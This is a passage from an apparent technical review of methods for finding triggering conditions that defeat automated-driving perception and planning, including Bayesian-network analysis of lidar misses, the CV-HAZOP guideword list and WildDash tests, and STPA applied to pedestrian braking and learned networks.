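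The sweeper's hand-written rules made the errors worse. It was supposed to stop and wait for pedestrians but steer around obstacles. When the camera failed to recognise a person, the lidar still detected something, so the sweeper treated the person as a static obstacle and tried to drive around them. When leaves covered the camera, the sweeper kept driving because it had no effective check on whether its sensors were usable. An engineer could have found both weaknesses by reading the design and asking what would happen if the camera missed someone.

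### Using recorded misses to extend the list

Both the matrix and the ontology depend on somebody having thought of the cause. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) also start with an expert list, but then use a detector's recorded errors to look for causes missing from it. Their test car, driven mostly on European motorways, had four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other cars.

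They represent the list as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In their first version, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (one object hiding another) and truncation (an object lying partly outside the field of view) affect whether the detector misses a car. Experts drew the arrows, and the team filled in the tables by counting. For example, the probability of missing a largely hidden car with no reflection or truncation is the fraction of such cars that the detector missed.

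To search for new conditions, the team set aside a fifth of the data. For each record in it, they used the Bayesian network to find the probability of the actual outcome. The record's *p*-value is the share of training records with outcomes at least as improbable. When more than 5 per cent of the records in a scene had *p*-values below 0.05, the team sent the scene to the experts. On average, they sent about 3.7 per cent of test scenes.

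In the run that the experts examined for missed cars, they saw no new cause in 29 scenes and suggested at least one in 33. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. In eight cases they blamed errors in the labels, so the detector may have been right. The team then added some of the suggestions to the Bayesian network, one at a time, and counted the surprising scenes again:

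| Suggested cause of misses | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban road | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether the other vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for road type was inconclusive because only 863 of roughly 200,000 data points came from urban roads. Cars on trailers were not tested because the data had no label for them.

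Traffic density does not appear in any lidar equation, so an analyst tracing the beam's path might never have listed it. However, the drop in surprising scenes shows only that the new diagram predicts misses better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable could explain the link between traffic density and misses, and that a scene can be surprising by chance. The method also can't flag a failure that is common in the training data, because the Bayesian network will have learned to assign it a high probability.

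Adee's doctoral thesis on the same data, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), maps the probability of a miss in cells of 20 by 10 metres around the car. Heavy occlusion raised this probability a great deal, while rain and reflections raised it only slightly. Adee suspects that the data contained only light rain, which would make the small effect of rain consistent with the physics.

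The maps also show why the choice of variables matters. Dense traffic both hides cars and affects misses in other ways, which distorts a simple comparison of hidden and visible cars. The usual correction calculates the probability of a miss at each traffic density and then averages the results by how common each density is:

P(miss | do(hidden)) = Σ P(miss | hidden, density) × P(density)

Here "do" means setting the occlusion while leaving the traffic as it is. In one cell, the correction raised the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden car from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee points out that with an acceptance limit of 0.8, developers who skipped the correction would have wrongly accepted the detector's performance there.

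### Beyond the receiver

Analysts can extend the calculation from the sensor to the software that processes its signal when that software is hand-written, because it has explicit rules they can read, unlike a neural network. Suppose a program reports an obstacle only if at least five lidar points lie within half a metre of one another. An analyst can work out how many points a child would return at each distance and find where the count drops below five.

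The radar matrix of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has the same limit. Its columns for physical effects distinguish a bridge from a film of water on the sensor. But for grouping points, tracking objects and classifying them, the entry for nearly every cause is either "false negative" or "false positive, false negative". The camera matrix does have a column headed "Not in learning data", and its rows include pedestrians' clothes, baggage and posture. That is a useful reminder, but no equation gives a threshold for unfamiliar clothes.

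Predicting the vehicle's behaviour is even harder when a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes such end-to-end systems as losing safety unpredictably when bad weather or image distortion impairs perception. Even if analysts calculate the loss of contrast correctly, they might not know whether the car will brake.

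A physical threshold can also be too pessimistic. The stop-sign detector in Hawkins's example kept its required score in a fair amount of artificial haze, even though any haze reduces contrast. But when noise completely buries a target's signal, better training cannot recover it from that measurement, and the network can at best infer the target from earlier frames or another sensor. These conditions stay on the list when developers retrain the network, whereas failures on clean signals can appear or disappear with each new version. To anticipate failures on clean signals, analysts need prompts about how software might misread a good image. CV-HAZOP, a guideword checklist for computer vision, is meant to supply them.

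## Guideword analysis of vision and perception

Guideword analysis takes a fixed list of short prompts, such as "no", "more" and "other than", and applies each one to every part of a system. Its best-known form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) traces it to the chemical industry, where engineers used it to analyse flows through pipework. An engineer who combines "less" with "pressure" has to ask what could lower the pressure in a pipe and what would happen as a result.

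A HAZOP team first draws a model of the system and divides it into parts. It lists the parameters that describe each part, then pairs every parameter with every guideword. The team skips pairs that have no meaning. For each of the others, it records what the deviation would mean, its consequence, and whether that is a hazard.

### One row from start to finish

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies HAZOP to computer vision as a whole. One row of the analysis combines the part "object", the parameter "texture" and the guideword "no", meaning that an object has no texture and so appears uniform. The hazard is that "no reliable correspondences can be found".

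This hazard concerns stereo vision, which measures distance by finding the same point in the images from two cameras. The distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras, and *d*, the disparity, is how many pixels the point shifts from one image to the other. Suppose that *f* is 700 pixels and *B* is half a metre. A lorry 35 metres away then has a disparity of 10 pixels. If its side is plain white, each patch looks like the next, and the program may settle on a disparity of 8 pixels. That would put the lorry at about 44 metres, and a planner that trusted the figure would brake too late.

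The row identifies a large plain surface ahead of the car as a potential triggering condition. Unlike the calculation for a lidar in fog, it gives no threshold, so the team still has to use test images to find out how plain and how large the surface must be.

### Building the list

Zendel's team at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets one or more objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss of information along the way.

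The model has seven parts, called "locations": light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects in relation to one another, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. For example, the medium's parameters are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

The team started with seven standard guidewords and added ten for space and time, such as "close / remote" and "faster / slower". These are some of the resulting rows:

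| Location and parameter | Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | Glare on a partly shiny object disturbs recognition |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses similar objects in a regular row |
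| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | The algorithm takes a reflection inside the lens for an object |

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. At least three contributors covered each location, and the contributors then compared their answers. The work took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. In the doctoral thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) reports that the version now online has 1,470.

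### The stereo-vision trial

To test the list, six vision experts assessed its 947 entries for stereo vision. They judged 552 not applicable and could not decide 106 from the test images alone, which left 289. They then looked for at least one example of each remaining entry in three public datasets: two Middlebury sets of indoor scenes and KITTI, which shows roads.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 | Error ratio for the six programs |
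|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% | 1.15 to 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% | 1.47 to 1.97 |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% | 1.05 to 2.23 |

Most of the hazards found in the three datasets involved overexposure, underexposure, plain surfaces or one object hiding another. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor appeared in none of the datasets. A stereo program could therefore score well on all three without being tested under those conditions.

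The last column comes from a second step. The experts outlined each hazard in the image, and the team ran six stereo programs. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or the program gave no value. The error ratio is the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines divided by the share across whole images. A ratio of 2.23 means errors were more than twice as common in the outlined areas as in the images as a whole.

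A high ratio could have come from measuring small patches rather than from the hazards, so the team added two controls. One replaced each outline with a box of equal size in the same place, and the other moved that box to a random position. Error rates in the random boxes were close to those for whole images, so patch size did not matter. Rates in the boxes over the hazards were close to those inside the outlines, which showed that the error rate depended on the patch's location.

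KITTI's ratios vary the most, partly because its reference distances come from a laser scanner. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. Only 37 per cent of the pixels inside the outlines had a reference value, so some of the worst errors may have gone uncounted.

The trial is good evidence that experts using the list can point to areas where stereo programs struggle. It had no comparison group of experts working without the list, so it can't show how much the guidewords added to the experts' own knowledge. It also didn't measure how many errors occurred in places that no entry described.

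A larger limitation for automated driving is that all six programs were hand-designed stereo matchers. An analyst can work out from their rules for comparing patches why they fail on a plain surface. The trial does not show that the list predicts the errors of a learned detector.

### Later tests on learned networks

In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) rewrote the list for stereo vision and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. The full text, included in Zendel's thesis, shows that one of the matchers, MC-CNN, used a neural network trained to tell whether two patches match, a much narrower task than recognising a pedestrian. The analysts had also preferred images that showed each hazard most strongly, so the difficulty of those images is not surprising.

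In 2018, Zendel's team released WildDash, a collection of driving images for testing networks that assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The team adapted the list to this task but could not find enough images to test each entry separately, so it merged the entries into ten groups. It then rated each group as absent, low or high in every image.

For a network trained on 18,000 street images, the team reported impacts from 0.03 for particles such as fog and rain to 0.47 for overexposure. The smaller values mean little. The published figures equal

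1 − min(*L*, *H*) / max(*L*, *N*)

where *N*, *L* and *H* are the network's scores on images with no, low and high severity. Because *L* appears in both the minimum and the maximum, the result can never be negative, and random variation alone will usually produce a positive impact. Occlusion has an impact of 0.05, although the network scored 26.4 on images without it and 30.4 on those with the most. The result for overexposure is more convincing, since the score fell from 32.2 to 23.5 and then to 17.0.

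WildDash2, the team's 2022 successor, has about 5,000 images and adds a significance test. The table gives the drop in a score that combines how many objects and regions a network finds with how accurately it outlines them. The first network was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a large set of street images, and the second is the same network trained further on a mixture that was half WildDash2 images. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the condition had no effect.

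| Condition | Drop, first network | *p* | Drop, second network | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or altered road surface | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% | 0.0595 |
| Dirt or reflections on the windscreen | 28.7% | 0.0015 | 26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 12.3% | 0.1502 | 6.1% | 0.1115 |

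For the first network, seven of the ten groups had *p*-values below 0.05. The exceptions were lens distortion, a visible car bonnet, and unusual vehicles or clothing. This is the best evidence here that conditions from a guideword list also degrade learned perception. But it applies only to broad groups, and most engineers would have listed fog and darkness without a HAZOP. The test also compared different images, with no equivalent of the random boxes, so a foggy scene may be harder for reasons other than fog.

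Both networks were tested on the same images, so much of the first network's loss of performance on altered road surfaces and in the dark must have come from what it had learned. The second network did only slightly better than the first on images with windscreen dirt. This is consistent with dirt hiding part of the scene, but the training images may also have contained too few useful examples.

The last group in the table is the closest to the pedestrian in a dinosaur suit, and it has the weakest evidence. Only 0.5 per cent of the WildDash2 images, about 25, showed unusual vehicles or clothing to a high degree, so the test can't establish whether the guidewords predict failures of this kind.

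### Starting from the wrong output

CV-HAZOP works forward from the scene, while Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, apply guidewords to the perception software's output and then work out the effect on the vehicle. They prefer a model of information flow to STPA, which has its own prompts for unsafe commands, because a perception system processes information.

They revise the standard guidewords to fit perception errors. "No" means that the software misses something in the scene, "as well as" that it detects something that is not there, and "other than" that it misclassifies something, as when a Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light. "Reverse" covers a change of sign, as when the software reports that a pedestrian is walking away from the car instead of towards it. They drop "before" and "after" and add "intermittent" for an object that the software keeps losing or reclassifying,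 as happened with the woman struck by Uber's test car in Tempe.

Molloy and McDermid's ten guidewords overlap. They accept that "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" might reduce to missing objects and detecting objects that aren't there, but they keep "more" and "less" to describe errors in counting several objects of the same class.

In one of their worked rows, the function is automated lane centring, the parameter is the recognition of lane markings and the guideword is "other than". The deviation is that the software takes some other marking for a lane marking. On a motorway the car may then drive onto the hard shoulder, and in a town it may enter a cycle lane or mount the pavement. The row lists four causes:

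- "Incorrect interpretation of Camera data"
- a camera value that is out of range
- environmental factors that obscure the markings
- a conflict between the sensor and the car's internal data

None of these is specific enough to be a triggering condition. A tester needs to know that the cause might be a tar seam in low sun or an old line at roadworks, but the row gives only "incorrect interpretation". An analyst would have to search a list such as CV-HAZOP, or recorded failures, for conditions that could cause the deviation.

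The rows are more useful for hand-written logic. Applying "reverse" to the distance of a vehicle ahead gives a negative distance, which is physically impossible for a forward-facing radar. The analyst can require a check that rejects such values, and a programmer can write it. Similarly, "intermittent" prompts the analyst to ask what the tracking code does when an object's label changes. Uber's software discarded the object's past positions when this happened.

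Molloy and McDermid also want the analysis to shape how the network is trained, through requirements on the training data or on the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. Their one specific recommendation is to train on more scenes from less structured places, with fewer straight lines and right angles, because networks can be misled by geometric illusions much as people can. This recommendation comes from research on illusions, not from any row of their tables.

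They consider the objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway. They reply that deployed vehicles have shown these malfunctions, so designers do not always catch them. This is a fair reason to do the analysis, but it does not show that the analysis would have caught those malfunctions.

### Guidewords for data and labels

A loss of visual information, as in fog, is a different problem from a gap in the labels, as with the person in the dinosaur suit.

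CV-HAZOP's model leaves out the second problem by design. The original paper assumes that all the necessary data about the scene exist and that "every necessary interpretation of it is given", so later steps can only lose or distort information. The algorithm is one of the seven locations, but the paper's examples of what can go wrong there are rounding errors and similar processing losses. An analyst considering "other than" for an object's texture may still think of a costume. The row would then record that the detector might miss the person, but not whether anyone had decided that the shape counts as a person.

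Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, include the development process in the analysis. They divide a system into three levels: the working system with its sensors and data links, the process of building the neural network, and the inside of the network. The second level covers data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings, and deployment. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

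They give some guidewords new meanings at the second level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. One deviation leads to low prediction accuracy, and its causes include missing data, incomplete data and labelling mistakes. They call this a latent hazard because it cannot harm anyone until the network controls hardware. They also include attacks, such as someone contaminating the training data.

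This puts labelling in front of the analysts, which neither CV-HAZOP nor the lane-centring tables do. But a "mistake" in labelling implies that a right label exists. To find a specification gap, analysts have to apply the guidewords to the labelling rules themselves. For the pedestrian and stop-sign detectors discussed earlier, that might look like this:

| Guideword | Applied to the labelling rules | Question it raises |
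|---|---|---|
| No | There is no rule for this case | Does a stop sign that is 90 per cent hidden need a label? |
| As well as | An object fits two classes | Is a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian or a cyclist? |
| Part of | A class covers only some of its members | Do the pedestrian examples include people who are squatting? |
| Other than | An object looks like a different class | Is a person in a dinosaur suit a pedestrian? |

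So guidewords can expose a gap in the labels before anyone trains a network, if the analysis includes the labelling rules. Like any document review, they cannot show how labellers applied the rules or what the network learned.

The work on WildDash2 gives an example of that limit. The written rules of Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, two widely used street-image datasets, class pickups as trucks. But when Zendel's team checked the vehicles in Mapillary Vistas, it found that labellers had marked 2,654 pickups as cars and only 33 as trucks. Someone who read only the rules would have missed this, and a network trained on those images would have learned to class pickups as cars.

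The team found these problems while combining four datasets under one set of classes. They also found that a kerb in Mapillary Vistas could count as either pavement or terrain under the Cityscapes rules. Comparing the rules of two datasets and then checking a sample of the labels is therefore a useful addition to guidewords, because it finds disagreements that a single team, used to its own definitions, might miss.

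### Dependence on the team

The same guideword can prompt different ideas in different analysts. "Other than" applied to an object's texture may make one analyst think of camouflage, another of a mural and a third of nothing. Zendel's team therefore had several people work on each location. In 2017, Zendel and colleagues reported that analysts might also interpret a generic entry already on the list in considerably different ways, so they wrote one agreed description of what an image must show to satisfy each entry. This reduced the stereo list to 117 entries. They also found that such a list needs revision after its first use.

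The usual reply to this weakness is that a checklist makes omissions visible. The stereo trial showed that KITTI had no identified example of 213 of the 289 relevant hazards, and each missing entry described an image that someone could collect. A reviewer can also ask why a team left a particular combination blank. Free brainstorming leaves no comparable record. Only a direct comparison can show whether a second team, or a language model acting as an analyst, would fill in the same combinations.

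A grid of guidewords and parameters can reveal omissions only among the parameters it lists. If nobody lists a parameter, there are no blank combinations for a reviewer to notice. CV-HAZOP has 52 parameters for light, objects, cameras and algorithms, but none for the people who label the images, so a team could fill in every combination without discussing what counts as a pedestrian. The number of entries is also a poor measure of completeness, because a team can increase it by splitting one parameter into two.

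## STPA: tracing hazards back through the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from a possible harm rather than a list of parameters. Analysts draw a diagram of what controls what in the vehicle, then work backward from the harm to the commands that could cause it and the reasons for those commands. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the method, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one of many ways to find triggering conditions and illustrates it in an annex.

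STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it covers accidents in which every part works. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. During descent, the lander's legs unfolded and shook the sensors in its footpads. The sensors sent a brief signal, as designed, and the computer shut down the engines, as specified. The lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. Its software had no rule against stopping the engines without a current indication of landing. According to Thomas, the safety assessment missed this because it relied on methods that look for failed parts.

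### From an injury back to the low sun

Standard STPA has four steps. For SOTIF, Graubohm and colleagues add a fifth, in which analysts name the triggering conditions. The table applies all five to a car that does not brake for a pedestrian in its lane because low sun has blinded a sensor.

| Step | Entry for this example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify losses and hazards | Loss: death or injury. Hazard: the car comes too close to a pedestrian |
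| 2. Model the control structure | Perception reports objects to a planner, which sends a trajectory to a motion controller, which commands the brakes |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The motion controller gives no brake command with a pedestrian in the lane |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | It gives no command because perception reports no pedestrian |
| 5. Name the triggering conditions | Low sun shines into the camera |

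An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Analysts check every command in the diagram for these four faults. The motion controller might never command braking, command too little, start too late, or release the brakes before the car has stopped. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 14 metres during each second of delay.

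A loss scenario explains how the unsafe command comes about and leads to the loss. Thomas sorts the explanations into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem lies. For the missing brake command, they are:

- The controller's input correctly shows a pedestrian, but the controller does not command braking.
- A pedestrian is in the lane, but the controller's input does not show one.
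- The controller commands braking, but the command does not reach the brakes.
- The brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow down.

Low sun belongs to the second class. In the fifth step, Graubohm and colleagues also record the functional insufficiency that connects the scenario to the condition. Here, low sun can dazzle a sensor, and the perception system may not be robust enough with the sensors it has. A developer can then trace the missed braking back to the sun, or start from the sun and look up everything it might cause.

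### One hazard and 103 loss scenarios

Graubohm and colleagues tried the method on a level 4 vehicle, which needs no driver within its operational design domain but may have a remote operator. The hazard was that the vehicle could come too close to a pedestrian through either of two hazardous behaviours, failing to stop or steering towards the person.

They applied the four prompts to the planned trajectory, the control commands and the remote operator's commands, and found 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved remote operator errors, because human error needs its own analysis. For the other 12, they used a general causal model from the handbook to work out why each might occur. They also distinguished a pedestrian who has been in the lane for some time from one who steps out just ahead of the car. This produced 103 loss scenarios.

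Only 55 of the 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition. The rest mainly concerned faults in control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262. The team linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, including low sun, rain, a wet road and dirt on the vehicle. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 conditions. Developers can use these links to set priorities, since a condition that appears in 40 scenarios deserves an early test.

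The totals depend heavily on the level of detail. Splitting the pedestrian's approach into two cases added scenarios, while grouping weather broadly kept the number of conditions down. ISO suggests finer weather categories, with rain, sleet, hail, falling snow and settled snow kept separate. The team chose to stop at 18 conditions because these covered the main dimensions and were enough to try out the method, so 18 is not an estimate of how many conditions could make a car hit a pedestrian.

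One of the team's main findings is that STPA does not identify hazards. Analysts must list them in the first step. This may be easy for an established type of system whose hazards are all known, but researchers are still working on systematic ways to find the hazards of automated driving.

STPA does not supply the hazardous behaviours either. If the analyst forgets one, the analysis also omits every unsafe command, scenario and condition derived from it. Most published analyses go straight from the hazard to the unsafe commands without listing the behaviours, which makes such an omission harder to notice.

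Graubohm and colleagues also found the instructions for the fourth step too vague to yield a list of triggering conditions on their own, so they added the fifth. The example in ISO 21448 stops at "causal factors" without sorting them into triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies and wrong outputs. It also skips the concrete loss scenarios. The team thinks this could severely limit the search, because analysts would consider only the insufficiencies they already know. It is still unclear how to check that an STPA was thorough and whether the method scales from one hazard to a whole vehicle.

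### The brainstorming dispute

Zhijing Zhu and three co-authors considered STPA as an alternative to the matrix they proposed for finding triggering conditions in *Systematization and Identification of Triggering Conditions* (2022). Graubohm and colleagues report that Zhu's team objected that STPA gives no guidance on drawing the control structure and too little structure for deriving scenarios and causes, which leaves analysts to brainstorm haphazardly.

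SAE J3187 (2022), an industry guideline on STPA, covers the use of STPA for SOTIF and includes a case study of a low-speed automated vehicle. But Graubohm and colleagues note that the guideline only mentions the similarity between describing loss scenarios and finding triggering conditions, without examining it.

They concede both gaps but argue that STPA is still usable, though harder to use. They reply that analysts search for the causes of a specific hazard, one unsafe command at a time, and draw on several sources of information. The search therefore does not depend on the experience and ideas of individuals, and analysts can use it to check and extend a list that experts have already made.

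The reply is convincing for the third and fourth steps. Two teams with the same diagram should both get from "no brake command" to "perception reports no pedestrian", because the diagram has an arrow from perception to the planner. The reply is less convincing for the fifth step, because the diagram shows the vehicle's surroundings as a single box, with no mention of the sun. In Graubohm and colleagues' example, the analysts name low sun and then explain how it could dazzle a sensor.

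Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, discusses a similar complaint, that finding scenarios "feels ad-hoc" compared with finding unsafe control actions. His four classes partly address this, because a reviewer can check whether the analysts considered all four for every unsafe command. To find the causes within a class, he suggests asking experts on the system, which took less than 15 minutes in one real project. For more rigour, analysts can work through a general model of a controller and ask about its responsibilities, decision rules and internal picture of the world, and how it updates that picture.

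Thomas lists 14 applications of this process and reports that every one uncovered critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. That is encouraging, but reviewing a system a second time with any method might also uncover overlooked scenarios. The process also helps most in finding problems inside the controller, and an expert still has to know that low sun is a problem for the camera.

### A US analysis of a highway chauffeur

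*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) is a larger analysis that shows where triggering conditions come from in practice. It examines a generic level 3 highway chauffeur, which drives on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. Becker, Brewer and Yount worked at the Volpe Center for the US road safety agency NHTSA and followed the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. Their study was analytical, with no simulation or testing.

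Their third step was almost mechanical. The system had three commands: shift sideways within the lane, change lanes, and ask the driver to take over. The analysts listed the circumstances that matter for each command. For a lane change, the target lane had four possible states and the current lane had two, which makes eight combinations. They considered each combination under six prompts instead of the usual four, which gave them 48 cases to judge. They then used an algorithm to merge cases that differed only in irrelevant details.

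The study uses the term "triggering events" for what ISO now calls potential triggering conditions. Its results were:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Hazards at the level of the vehicle | 4 |
| Triggering events from limits of the camera, radar, GPS or maps | 20 |
| Triggering events from limits of the algorithms | 35 |
| Triggering events from limits of the system in general | 4 |
| Triggering events from foreseeable misuse | 22 |
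| Example measures against them | 126 |

Graubohm and colleagues list this study among those that, in their view, wrongly suggest STPA can identify hazards. Becker and colleagues report that they derived their four hazards from the unsafe control actions, but their procedure compares each case with a preliminary list of hazards and adds any new ones. Someone therefore had to start the list, as Graubohm and colleagues maintain, although the analysis could extend it.

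The two teams also define "hazardous behaviour" differently. Becker and colleagues equate it with an unsafe control action, while Graubohm and colleagues reserve the term for the motion of the vehicle. Distinguishing unsafe control actions from vehicle motion is useful because one motion can have several causes. A car may fail to stop because the planner sent the wrong trajectory or because the motion controller did not follow the right one.

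Becker and colleagues began their search for triggering events with known limits of the sensors and algorithms. They then used STPA to look for further causes, drawing on 210 variables that describe roads, weather and the behaviour of other road users. Many of these variables came from a US database of fatal crashes. They were meant to "stimulate brainstorming", not to serve as a checklist.

The variables in the crash data did give the analysts ideas. One was a lead vehicle that swerves, which matters because a common strategy when lane markings are unclear is to follow the vehicle ahead. Another was crosswinds, which a camera cannot detect. Low sun was also on the list. The study marks "Reflected Glare, Bright Sunlight, Headlights" as a direct cause of camera trouble, and a pedestrian in the lane as something that could make the situation more challenging. This is close to the example of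 the missed pedestrian, although the study did not cover braking. But the analysis included the sun because somebody had put it on a list of variables, which supports Zhu's criticism of the last step.

Many of the 35 entries for algorithms only restate the wrong output. For example, Becker and colleagues list a free-space algorithm that misjudges how much room there is in the next lane, which gives a tester little to work with. Some entries for the tracking software are much more specific. When two vehicles are close together and one changes lanes, the tracker may delete its record of the other, a situation a tester can stage with two cars. The analysts had only a generic system and no code to inspect, so a team with access to a real tracker could also check whether its rules would delete the record.

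### When the box is a neural network

Suppose the hand-written part of the system brakes only for obstacles that both the camera and the lidar report. An analyst who asks why there was no brake command can find this rule in the code. Anything that blinds either sensor could prevent braking, so low sun in the camera and mud on the lidar are both potential triggering conditions. The analyst has then used STPA to connect known sensor weaknesses to a danger for the pedestrian and to identify the rule to change.

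Now suppose that the sun is low but a person looking at the camera image could still see the pedestrian. A neural network processes the image and detects nobody. The analyst can record that the classification is wrong and that the car therefore does not brake, but can't trace the error further because the network has no rule to read. The analyst has to draw on general knowledge of cameras and networks to suggest the low sun as the cause. If the cause were instead that the pedestrian was wearing a dinosaur suit, every entry down to the wrong classification would be the same.

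STPA normally separates flaws in a controller's algorithm from flaws in its internal model of the world. Graubohm and colleagues could not distinguish the possible causes of these two kinds of flaw in the vehicle's control units, and suggested that analysts could save effort by merging the categories. The two would be even harder to separate in a trained network, because training fits the algorithm and the internal model together.

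STPA still helps with learned perception by showing which errors matter. The scenario in which perception reports a pedestrian too late leads to a requirement on how early it must report one, which testers can measure. Testers still have to find the scenes that cause the delay, as they do with Czarnecki and Kuwajima's error patterns.

### Extending the diagram to training

One response is to include the network's development in the control structure. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. All but two modelled only the system's operation, not its development. Four of the 31 used the analysis to create test cases.

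To fill this gap, they propose DeepSTPA, which extends the diagram in two directions. It adds the stages of machine learning, from preparing data to deployment, and it opens up the network to show its layers. Their case study is an emergency braking system that learned by reinforcement, meaning that it tried actions and received rewards for good ones. Ordinary STPA reaches the finding that the system does not provide the correct action signal. DeepSTPA then adds possible reasons:

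- The developers designed an incomplete reward function.
- They chose the wrong training settings.
- A layer scans its input in windows so large, or steps so wide, that it loses information.
- The network's estimate of an action's value differs from the true value.

For the last of these, Qi and colleagues list deeper causes such as poor generalisation and too few rewards during training. They note that a fuller list would need specialists in reinforcement learning.

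None of these entries is a condition on the road. Poor generalisation could explain a failure in low sun, in snow or with a person in costume, so a tester cannot use it to choose among them. The oversized windows are more useful, but an analyst still has to infer from them that small or distant pedestrians are worth testing.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and their causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially", but at a lower cost. This is their own qualitative judgement, and it rests largely on DeepSTPA modelling more control actions, which leaves room for more entries. The comparison does not establish whether any of the extra entries would help find a real failure.

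*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to naming conditions. It analyses an end-to-end system for motorway driving, in which developers train perception, prediction and planning together. Its control structure runs from choosing training scenes to deployment and treats the developers' choices as control actions. Unsafe actions include leaving out vehicles weaving between lanes at motorway ramps and leaving out the strong light contrasts at tunnel entrances and exits. In the pedestrian example, the equivalent would be to leave out people seen against a low sun.

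Entries like this are useful because the data team can see from them what to collect. But the prompt "not provided" only directs analysts to consider what might be missing, and they already had to know that tunnels are difficult for cameras. A scene that nobody thinks of will be absent from both the training data and the analysis.

Kou and colleagues also look for the causes of the unsafe actions. For missed debris on the road, they suggest too few training examples, poor labels for small objects, and a network design that is bad at extracting small features. They therefore require a special dataset and labelling standards for small obstacles. The labelling standards could close a specification gap, for example by settling how large a piece of debris must be to need a label. Developers would have to test a particular network to find out which of the three causes applies to it, and Kou and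 colleagues did not test a trained model.

They overstate their approach when they describe it as decomposing the "black box" of AI. The system they chose has separate modules with explicit interfaces, so analysts can ask whether perception or prediction made an error. That question does not apply to a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, a design the study does not cover. Even in the modular system, analysts can only guess why an error occurred inside the perception module.

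Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) recommend STPA among other methods for analysing AI models, although they use a cause tree for their own example of hands-off driving outside the permitted domain. They suggest that a hazard analysis such as STPA could lead to a requirement that the system compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score fell below 0.80, the system would have to alert the driver and begin slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

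A similar rule could protect the pedestrian by slowing the car whenever perception became uncertain, even if developers had not identified low sun as a triggering condition. This works only if the confidence score falls when the network starts to make mistakes. If the network wrongly reports an empty lane with high confidence, the car will keep going. Developers need images of pedestrians in low sun to find out whether that happens.

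## Finding conditions that defeat planning logic

An engineer who can read a planner's rules can ask what situation would break each one. Each such situation is a potential triggering condition, often defined by a number such as a speed or a friction value. Conrad and Schildbach did this for their motorway planner, which uses model predictive control. It plans six seconds ahead but replans with new data when the car has driven only the beginning of that plan.

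In the planner's optimisation problem, a model of the car predicts its motion from the steering and drive commands. A cost function rewards progress and penalises abrupt commands, closeness to obstacles and distance from the middle of the lane. Constraints rule out collisions, skidding and traffic offences, and the plan must end in a safe state, such as a standstill.

### Conditions found in the rules

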